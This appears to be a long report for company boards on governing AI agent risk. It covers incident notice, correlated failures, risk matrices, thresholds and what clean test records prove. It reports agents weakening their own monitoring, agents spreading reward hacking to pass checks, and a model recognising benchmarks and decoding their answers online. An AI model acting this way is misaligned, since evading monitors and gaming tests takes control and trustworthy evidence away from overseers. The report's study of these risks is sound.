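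The notice was also slow to have any effect. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. Staff read it the next day, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A board should therefore ask whom the company would telephone, as well as how soon.

The distributor could require a first notice within 24 hours of a credible finding, even if the investigation has barely started. Lawyers will often prefer to wait because an early notice may be wrong, but it lets the owner of the affected system check its own records and possibly close the gap before anything else gets in. A supplier that hears on Saturday about mistaken orders can avoid shipping them on Monday.

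OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem, as the disclosures before the White House accord showed. For the boards of Anthropic, Meta and other developers, the important date was probably 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They could have asked that week whether anyone had searched their company's past tests for something similar. This would have been a fairly easy request, and the same kind of search led OpenAI to the Australian breach.

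These questions are easier to write now than they would have been in May. But a director could have asked them without foreseeing the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, because they all concern how a company would notice a problem or what an agent has permission to do.

### Many users of one model

Suppose each of 500 companies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a particular failure each year. If the companies fail independently, the failure will happen at one of them about every two years. If they all use the same model, and only a flaw in that model can cause the failure, the average number of failures per year is the same, but all 500 companies would fail at once, about once in a thousand years. Real companies fall somewhere in between because they give their agents different tools and limits.

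Each board would see the same one-in-a-thousand risk in both cases, but recovery would be harder if many companies failed at once. If only the distributor had ordered too much, suppliers might take some goods back and the bank might extend its credit. If hundreds of distributors had done so on the same night, suppliers would have no room for the returns, and the estimated 15% loss on each order could be far too low. An insurer that expected one claim a year would receive hundreds at once. A board that relies on insurance or a supplier's goodwill should ask whether either would still be available if many other companies had the same failure at the same time.

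The same problem can occur inside one company. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, which may be the only practical way to watch so many actions. Suppose one in 100 of the ordering agent's orders is wrong, and a second agent misses one in 100 of the wrong orders. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one order in 10,000 will be both wrong and unnoticed. If the two agents use the same model and fail on the same cases, the figure could be close to one in 100, so the second agent would add almost nothing. Using a different model for the second agent would help, although models trained on similar data may share some flaws. A simple spending cap would not share those flaws because it doesn't depend on a model.

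Two suppliers can build their products on the same developer's model, so a second supplier may not provide a backup. The evidence should therefore identify the model and version each supplier uses. These details may be hard to get. In the IBM survey, 54% of executives acknowledged gaps in how their governance covered AI from vendors and partners, and only 21% monitored that risk continuously.

A supplier can also replace the model without changing the product's name. The treasurer's drill report must be less than 90 days old, but even a 30-day-old report is out of date if the supplier changed the model last week. Evidence about an agent should expire after a fixed time, and also whenever the agent's model, tools, permissions or supplier change. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes lead to a review, with light checks for small edits to an agent's instructions and a full review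 for a new model.

The board could ask, "What has changed since the last drill, and who has repeated it?" A contract that lets the supplier change models without notice is a useful warning sign. Some updates fix security holes, so the company can't always insist on repeating the drill before accepting them. It could accept these updates at once and lower the agent's spending cap until staff have repeated the drill.

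### Two frameworks written for agents

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework includes board members among the leaders who set goals for agents, decide which uses to permit and limit the agents' access to data. Those leaders also choose the overall approach to risk, including when staff must escalate a problem.

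Its case studies may help directors more than its general advice. Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, scored each type of request to its IT department on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A board could ask for the same three percentages and a list of the request types that have moved to a less supervised group since the last meeting.

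This method is good for sorting individual tasks, but it could miss a rare severe failure that begins with a minor one. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest-risk group because they are reversible. The company can withdraw an intruder's access, but it can't retrieve data the intruder has already copied. A check every two weeks would probably come too late to prevent the copying.

The framework also relies on human approval for important steps, including irreversible ones such as payments. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale, and that people who approve too many requests stop paying attention. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take.

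If the distributor's agent places 300 orders a day in normal operation and each takes two minutes to check, approving them all takes ten hours. If a fault raises the rate to four orders a minute, a reviewer would have 15 seconds for each. Unapproved orders do no harm while they wait, but a buyer facing 1,000 of them will be tempted to approve the whole batch. Human approval seems best for a few large or irreversible actions, with caps on everything else. IMDA leaves each company to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable, so the board still has to set the caps.

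Microsoft has taken a different approach, with rules for how the model itself should behave. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company had published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This approach relies less on people approving each step, which is an advantage when an agent works quickly, but it depends on successfully training the model to follow the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

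The draft is most useful to directors as a standard for questioning suppliers about their models. A board could ask how often the model continued a task after being told to stop, and who ran the test. OpenAI's October cases are a good reason not to accept a written code as evidence, since the agents weakened their monitoring even though they were presumably not meant to.

Either framework helps only if companies apply it, and many apparently skip their own rules when rushed. In EY's September survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster (also reported in Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). Neely reports that 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. A later EY survey of 1,754 business and government leaders found that 41% let agents make or approve material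 decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them (EconoTimes, 2026, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*).

More encouragingly, 92% of organisations in the September survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, but the result is plausible because agents are new and few companies have much practice limiting them. Neely suggests asking when a review last changed a decision to deploy. If the distributor has reviewed 20 agents and the answer is "never", the committee should probably look at how the reviewers work before it approves another agent.

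## Rating the risks without losing the rare severe ones

Companies usually record managers' answers to the board's questions in a risk register, a list with one entry per risk, and then plot the entries on a risk matrix for directors to read. The runaway payments the treasurer described appear on the same page as late deliveries and office fires. Directors choose what to discuss largely from the ratings on that page, and a rare severe failure can easily get a low rating.

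### From answers to a single page

Campos and colleagues suggest what a frontier developer's register should contain, and most of their fields would suit any company. Once the bank has agreed to cap payments, the distributor's entry for its invoice system might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | The treasurer |
| Level before controls | Up to $300 million in one night |
| Level after controls | Up to $15 million in any 24 hours |
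| Key risk indicator (a measurable sign of how large the risk is) | Cash and credit within the system's reach |
| Key control indicator (a measurable sign of whether the controls work) | The bank's confirmation of the cap, and the time staff took to halt payments in the latest drill |
| Action plan | A night-time drill before the end of the quarter |

To make the matrix, a risk officer scores each entry for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores. The register still contains the dollar amount the treasurer reported, but the matrix shows it as an impact score of 5.

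Boards have good reasons to like risk matrices, often called heat maps. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) mentions their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and the impression that long use has proved them. A committee with 20 minutes for AI can look over 40 risks at once, compare a data leak with a workplace injury, and see which risks have moved since last quarter. Manjula Talreja, a director on McKinsey's panel, recalled a security chief showing an audit committee a heat map of cyber risks, and said that with AI "those days are gone". Talreja meant that AI is changing whole businesses, but heat maps had problems long before AI.

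The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first and which can wait. This works well enough for small risks, because mistakenly leaving one for a quarter does little harm, but a severe risk left that long could destroy the company.

### Two risks on a five-by-five grid

Suppose a company much larger than the distributor has two AI risks to rate. Risk A is a pricing error that happens 20 times a year and costs $50,000 each time, for an expected loss of $1 million a year. Risk B is a failure with a 1 in 200 chance each year of costing $2 billion, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The company uses these bands.

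| Score | Likelihood | Cost of one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% a year | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% a year | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 10% to 50% a year | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 50% a year to once a year | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | More than once a year | Over $100 million |

Risk A scores 5 × 2 = 10 and Risk B scores 1 × 5 = 5, so A ranks higher even though its expected loss is a tenth of B's. If B's loss rises to $20 billion, its expected loss becomes $100 million a year, but its score stays at 5, lower than 15 of the grid's 25 cells. Even a 9% annual chance of losing $2 billion (an expected loss of $180 million) would only tie with Risk A, the pricing error.

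The problem arises partly because the top impact band has no upper limit and partly because the scores are multiplied. A likelihood score of 5 is five times a score of 1, but A happens 4,000 times as often as B, and B costs 40,000 times as much as A. The scores are labels for bands, so their product has no clear meaning.

A company can fix the ranking by making every band ten times as large as the one below, adding bands until they cover the largest possible loss, and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. If likelihood band 1 covers 0.1% to 1% a year and impact band 1 covers $10,000 to $100,000, A scores 5 + 1 = 6 and B scores 1 + 6 = 7. If B's loss is $20 billion, B scores 8. Each extra point means roughly ten times the expected loss. The Ministry of Defence's guidance similarly requires each axis to span the full range of possible outcomes.

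However, this only makes the matrix a better guide to expected loss, so the distributor's small payment mistakes and its $300 million failure would still rank equally.

### Cox's results

The problem with these two risks is common. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, as B does at $2 billion and $20 billion, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

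Cox's most striking result is that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the likelier risks tend to be less severe. This can happen even with a simple grid that has two bands on each axis, divided, for example, at a 50% chance and a $50 million loss. The grid rates a risk as medium if it is in the upper band on one axis, and low if it is in the lower band on both.

| Risk | Expected loss | Rating |
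|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of losing $35 million | $14 million | Low |
| 70% chance of losing $5 million | $3.5 million | Medium |
| 10% chance of losing $65 million | $6.5 million | Medium |

Both risks rated medium are smaller than the one rated low. The grid gets both comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get each right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, points out that many real situations mix frequent small risks with rare large ones. A company's AI risks probably follow this pattern, since staff tend to notice and fix anything that is both frequent and expensive.

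These results are about arithmetic, so they don't show how often matrices lead boards to make bad decisions. A board would rank its risks correctly if nearly all of them were either frequent and severe or rare and trivial. Cox also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. A review of 30 oil-industry papers, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that a company can correct some of the flaws but that others are harder to remove.

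A single risk can have many possible sizes, which is one of the harder problems with rating it. A fault in the distributor's ordering agent might cost $180,000 in half an hour or $223 million over a weekend. On the grid above, the first outcome has an impact of 2 and the second an impact of 5. A manager who rates the typical outcome will choose 2 in good faith, and the possible $223 million loss won't be recorded. The simplest remedy is to give the worst credible outcome its own entry.

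### How people read the same bands

Many matrices label their likelihood bands with words such as "rare" or "likely". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words in health information. People took "rare" to mean about 10% on average, whereas the European Commission's guidelines for describing drug side effects use it for 0.01% to 0.1%. A manager who reads "rare" as the public does could put an event with a 10% annual chance in the matrix's bottom band.

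Professionals also disagree about what these words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters what "likely" meant, and ten of them put it at 50% or less. One considered an avalanche "likely" if people would trigger it on eight slopes in 100. Research cited in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* suggests that giving readers a table that converts words into numbers helps only a little. Managers would do better to give a percentage instead of a word, even if they have to guess.

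The numbers on a risk matrix's axes also affect how well people compare risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested several designs on 2,699 people in the UK, using flood risks. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix scored about the same at comparing risks as people who read a short paragraph (7.6 and 7.2 out of 18). In the second, each band represented a risk five times larger than the one below. Labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4.

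This is a large improvement at no cost, and boards should probably adopt the better labels. But even with them, participants got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The participants were members of the public. Directors may be more used to such charts, although Sutherland and colleagues cite evidence that scientists also misread scales of this type.

### Whether a matrix starts a useful discussion

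Defenders of risk matrices often say that the exact scores don't matter because the point is to get managers and directors talking. They are partly right. Filling in a matrix makes managers list their risks, and if the treasurer rates the likelihood of a runaway payment as 1 while the risk officer rates it as 3, they may discover that one of them didn't consider weekends.

If this defence is right, discussion should bring people closer to agreement, or at least reveal why they differ. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, asked people to rate hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the differences to worldviews and beliefs that people seldom acknowledge. Ratings might vary less in a company that runs payment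 systems, where people can settle some disputes by running a drill. Still, directors are unlikely to benefit from a disagreement that the finished page doesn't show.

The order of discussion is a bigger problem. A committee with 20 minutes will start with the red cells, so even a good discussion may cover the pricing error and never reach a risk that scores 5.

A board that wants to keep its matrix could test whether it starts the discussion the board needs. Managers would rate each risk independently before they meet, and the page would show the full range of their ratings. The committee would begin with the highest-impact risks, whatever their colour. If the minutes of the next four meetings contain no decision about a severe risk, the matrix isn't starting that discussion.

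### A list ranked by severity alone

The alternative that takes the least work is a second page that ranks risks by their worst credible outcome and ignores likelihood. On the distributor's list, the invoice system would come first at $300 million and the ordering agent second at $223 million, both before controls. If managers ranked risks by what remains after controls, a cap that was written down but not enforced would be enough to remove the invoice system from the list. Next to each figure, the page should list the controls that prevent the loss and when someone last tested them.

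The drawback is that the list offers no way to choose between its items. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $300 million would rank below a one in a billion chance of losing $310 million. People can always imagine something worse, so the list will also fill up with far-fetched disasters unless the board has a rule for what counts as credible. The distributor's list stays short because it includes only outcomes that a system's permissions allow. A frontier developer would have several catastrophes at the top, and its board couldn't tell from the list alone which one to work on first.

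### Loss-exceedance curves

A loss-exceedance curve gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. Insurers commonly use such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes. The table shows points on the curve for Risks A and B combined, assuming the pricing errors happen independently of each other.

| Total loss in a year | Chance of exceeding it if B costs $2 billion | Chance if B costs $20 billion |
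|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 99% | 99% |
| $1.5 million | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| $10 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0% | 0.5% |

Making B larger did not change the matrix, but the difference is now easy to see in the last row. Directors can also look up the probability of a loss that would ruin the company and compare it with their risk appetite.

The drawback is that someone has to estimate the 0.5%, and the table would look just as precise if the true figure were 5%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a range of methods, from identifying the worst case to drawing a family of curves that also shows how confident the analysts are. A family of curves represents the uncertainty better than a single curve, but it takes specialists to produce and some training to read. The distributor could manage with three curves, based on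 the treasurer's best guess at the probability, ten times that guess and a tenth of it. If the board would make the same decision under all three, it doesn't need a better estimate.

### Limits on named scenarios

Before anyone estimates a risk, a board can also set the most it will accept, which Campos and colleagues call a risk tolerance. When the size of the harm is hard to measure, they would describe the scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a 10% limit on the probability of damage to critical infrastructure. They argue that regulators should ideally set these limits through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. This seems right when the harm would fall on the public, since a board has no obvious authority to accept a risk for people outside the company.

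All 12 developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance. Their policies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. A board with a limit worded this way could probably never show that management had broken it.

When a board sets limits one scenario at a time, the total risk can be much higher than any single limit. If it allows a 1% annual chance for each of ten independent scenarios, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10% a year. Campos and colleagues address this by treating risk tolerance as a budget that developers divide among different capabilities. A developer that uses more of its budget on coding ability, which might help hackers, has less left for other capabilities. The budget still leaves out scenarios that nobody has identified.

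### Thresholds that trigger controls

Directors can't observe a probability, so Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into pairs of measurements. When the key risk indicator reaches a threshold, the key control indicator must reach its own threshold. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need a specified level of security to keep the chance of about $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

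The distributor could apply the same method to permissions. Any system that can commit more than $20 million in 24 hours would need a cap it cannot change and a successful drill within the past 90 days. Staff could check both conditions without estimating how likely a fault is.

For frontier developers, the main difficulty is choosing what to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's depended on what a model could do, Google DeepMind's depended on how much extra harm it might cause, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

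Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a rate clearly above zero. The first models to complete it, both released in April 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and models do better with more computing power, so the rule has to fix the number of attempts and the amount of computing power in advance.

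Thresholds also go out of date quickly. By July 2026, leading models scored about 93% on Cybench, so the 60% threshold in the fictional example from 2025 would no longer distinguish between them. A committee that approves a threshold should ask which result would make the test useless, and have a replacement ready before models reach it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that a company measuring only capabilities can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. The company needs some model of how a capability leads to harm.

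### Newer models of AI losses

Researchers have started to build such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the usual steps. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into stages and estimate the harm without AI. They then choose test scores that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how those scores would change each stage, and run simulations to combine the answers. For a type of cyberattack, expected annual harm is roughly:

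Harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine types of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller business, and language models playing the part of experts estimated the others. The language models also estimated the ransomware scenario for comparison, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the models' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

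They also acknowledge that people find it hard to judge extreme events when asked, as their experts were, for the average harm and how uncertain that average is. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which means that a few enormous losses account for much of the total. They suggest modelling those losses separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, which an exceedance curve shows.

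Later work has not settled the matter. Using inputs they describe as illustrative, Anterola and colleagues estimated that keeping the added cyber harm from a capable model below $1 billion a year would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They gave no number for biological risks because they found the evidence too thin to support one, which was surely better than inventing one. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for tracking AI risk continuously, does not measure losses directly. Someone still has to specify how harmful each outcome would be and how much risk is acceptable, so a board couldn't use it to avoid setting its own risk appetite.

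*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The EU's code of practice nevertheless calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods. The methods that work for nuclear plants assume that engineers can list most of the ways a plant could fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

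Asking more experts doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of more than 200 experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' figures don't imply a total that high, but it would be worth asking them for the total directly. If they answered 30%, they would have to revise either that estimate or their views on how far the risks overlap.

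### What happened when banks modelled rare losses

Banks have already tried to calculate rare losses from operational risk, with much more data than anyone has about AI. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and includes fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published rules that let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against this risk, if their supervisors approved. Each model had to estimate the loss that the bank had only a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. The rules normally required just five years of the bank's own loss records, which banks supplemented with other banks' losses and imagined scenarios.

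A simplified calculation shows why this was so difficult. Suppose a bank has recorded 100 losses above $1 million in five years, or 20 a year. Its analysts assume that the chance of any one of these losses exceeding x million dollars is 1/xᵃ, where a lower a means a fatter tail. The loss size with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in a year is then about 20,000^(1/a) million dollars. If the analysts' best estimate of a is 1.2, the 95% margin of error with 100 records is about plus or minus 0.23.

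| Value of a | Loss with a 0.1% annual chance |
|---|---|
| 1.43 | $1.0 billion |
| 1.20 | $3.8 billion |
| 0.97 | $27 billion |

The same records fit all three answers. One more large loss or a different choice of curve could move the estimate by billions. Two banks with similar risks could therefore report very different capital needs, and a bank had an incentive to choose whichever reasonable model gave the lowest figure.

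In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the models, citing their complexity and the difficulty of comparing banks that used very different methods. It published the final replacement in December 2017. The standard formula starts with a measure based mostly on the bank's income. The bank must hold capital equal to 12% of the first €1 billion of this measure, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with a measure of €10 billion, that comes to about €1.5 billion. The formula then adjusts this figure for the bank's average losses over ten years, unless national authorities switch the adjustment off.

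The formula is crude. Two banks with the same income and loss history hold the same capital, even if one has much weaker controls, and the formula doesn't show either bank how its next disaster might happen. Its advantage is that a bank can't reduce the result by choosing a more convenient curve.

AI loss models rest on weaker data than the banks' models did. Companies have few records of severe AI losses, and a record from two years ago may describe a system with different permissions and a different underlying model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are growing. If that continues, a model fitted to past incidents could show the risk falling as the chance of ruin rises. According to the paper, if the tails of the loss distribution are fat enough, an insurer also can't make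 itself safer by selling more policies, because one loss could exceed all the others combined.

The models are still useful. The distributor's treasurer could use one to compare two controls, or to find out whether detection time matters more than order size. But the board shouldn't let a model's estimate loosen a fixed limit. The board's rule that no single fault may cost more than $20 million, or 8% of the company's equity, works much like the banks' standard formula. It doesn't depend on how likely a fault is, so nobody can relax it by arguing that a fault is ten times less likely than the board had thought.

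A frontier developer can't protect the public with a rule like this, because its own equity doesn't limit the harm a model could do to other people. Its board will have to use uncertain estimates, and should at least decide beforehand how to treat the uncertainty. Suppose the board will accept a 1% annual chance of a particular catastrophe, and credible experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 3%. Using the 3% estimate would be cautious, but would sometimes delay a safe model. Using the middle of the range would give management a reason to look for more optimistic experts.

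## Reading clean test results and incident-free years

Suppose the distributor's treasurer tells the audit committee that the payment system has gone five years without a serious incident, and that the supplier's latest model completed 3,000 test tasks without a harmful error. If true, these statements are good evidence that serious errors are uncommon. They are much weaker evidence about a failure with a 1% annual probability, because a company facing that risk would go five years without it about 95% of the time.

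### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose every test run has the same unknown chance p of failing, and no run affects another. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of p that satisfies

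(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The exact solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the distributor's AI systems carry out 2 million tasks a year, such as reading invoices and checking stock, that rate would mean 2,000 failures a year. The true number could be zero, but 3,000 runs are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take 6 million clean runs, or three years' worth of the systems' work.

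Five years without an incident count as five trials. The exact formula puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of an incident at 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45% a year. The 3/n shortcut gives 60%, because it is inaccurate for so few trials.

| Clean record | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% a year |
| 10 years | 26% a year |
| 30 years | 9.5% a year |
| About 300 years | 1% a year |
| 3,000 runs | 1 in 1,000 per run |
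| 6 million runs | 1 in 2 million per run |

The 45% figure is the highest chance of the payment system failing next year that is consistent with its record, and the best estimate is lower. Laplace's rule of succession, an old estimation method, assumes that every failure rate is equally likely beforehand and gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials. For five clean years that is 1 in 7, or 14%, which still seems far too high for a system with a payment cap. The rule leaves out everything the board knows apart from the five-year record.

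Five clean years should change a director's estimate of the risk of a rare failure very little. Suppose one director thinks the annual risk is 1 in 200 and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000. The first would expect five clean years with 97.5% probability and the second with 99.5%. After five clean years, a colleague who began undecided between them should favour the second view by only 50.5% to 49.5%. Nearly all justified confidence in the system therefore has to come from other evidence, such as drills and enforced caps.

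### Pooling experience across companies

A company with a 1 in 200 annual risk of a severe failure has a 95% chance of going ten years without one. Among 500 such companies, two or three would fail this way in a typical year, and if the failures were independent, there would be only about an 8% chance of a year with none. If reports from all 500 showed no failures in a year, the upper bound on the annual risk would be 0.6%. One company would need about 500 years without a failure to get the same bound.

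Directors can therefore learn more about rare failures from other companies than from their own. Many banks share anonymised records of operational losses through an association called ORX. For frontier developers, California's SB 53 directs the state's emergency services office to publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year from 2027. The distributor has no equivalent, but it could ask its insurer or trade association how many similar companies use such systems, how many have lost more than $20 million from one fault, and how the insurer or association would know if others had.

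A pooled rate may not apply to any particular company. An average of 1 in 200 could come from 450 companies with spending caps and almost no risk, plus 50 companies without caps and a 1 in 20 risk. The board needs to know which group the distributor is in. Pooling also works badly when the companies share an AI model and would fail together. Ten clean years at 500 companies might then provide little more evidence than ten clean years at one.

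### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but language models tend to fail repeatedly on the same inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school maths problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In an example from each of the other two models, a single value accounted for 81% of failures in one case and 86% in the other. A test that left out 2/7 would miss most of the first model's failures on that problem, however many runs it included.

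Repeating the same tasks also makes a test look larger than it is. If the supplier's 3,000 runs were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the model nearly always gave the same result on the same task, the test would amount to about 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 9.5%, and the distributor's 2 million tasks could include up to 190,000 failures instead of up to 2,000.

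Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat also cheated. A supplier that tests its agents one at a time could honestly report a low rate of cheating that would not hold when the agents work as a team.

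Test tasks also have to resemble the real ones, and small differences can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the models. For one request, the estimated chance that the small model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

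If the supplier replaced the model in July, only the last five months of the clean record apply to the present system. Behaviour can also change without a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

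More runs won't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. A model that can do this might pass all 3,000 runs and still misbehave in actual use.

Finally, a run counted as clean may contain a failure that nobody detected. The US standards agency NIST searched records of past AI tests for cheating and had people confirm each case, but warned that its search tool could still have missed some. If the company knows what share of failures it detects, it can correct the upper bound to 3/(n × share detected). For example, if the supplier's checks catch half of all harmful errors, the upper bound after 3,000 apparently clean runs is 1 in 500, or 4,000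 failures a year at the distributor. The company can measure the share detected by planting errors, like internal audit's false invoices, and counting how many are caught.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test

Running millions of tests is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from fewer. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses today may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions on any later attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each test query, looked at how it rose among the ten riskiest, and extended the pattern to much larger numbers of queries.

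In a simplified version, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) chance of producing the bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have produced no bad answers.

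Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. Underestimates are the more dangerous error. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler statistical method.

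An estimate that is off by a factor of ten may still be good enough for a board deciding whether a behaviour will happen once a year or once a day. The bigger difficulty is that the method assumes test queries and real queries come from the same population, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas the most popular models answer billions of queries a day.

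Newer methods mostly make the sampling more efficient. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer down by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. They also showed why a single answer per query is a poor test. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, answered 1.6% of harmful queries when given each query once, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

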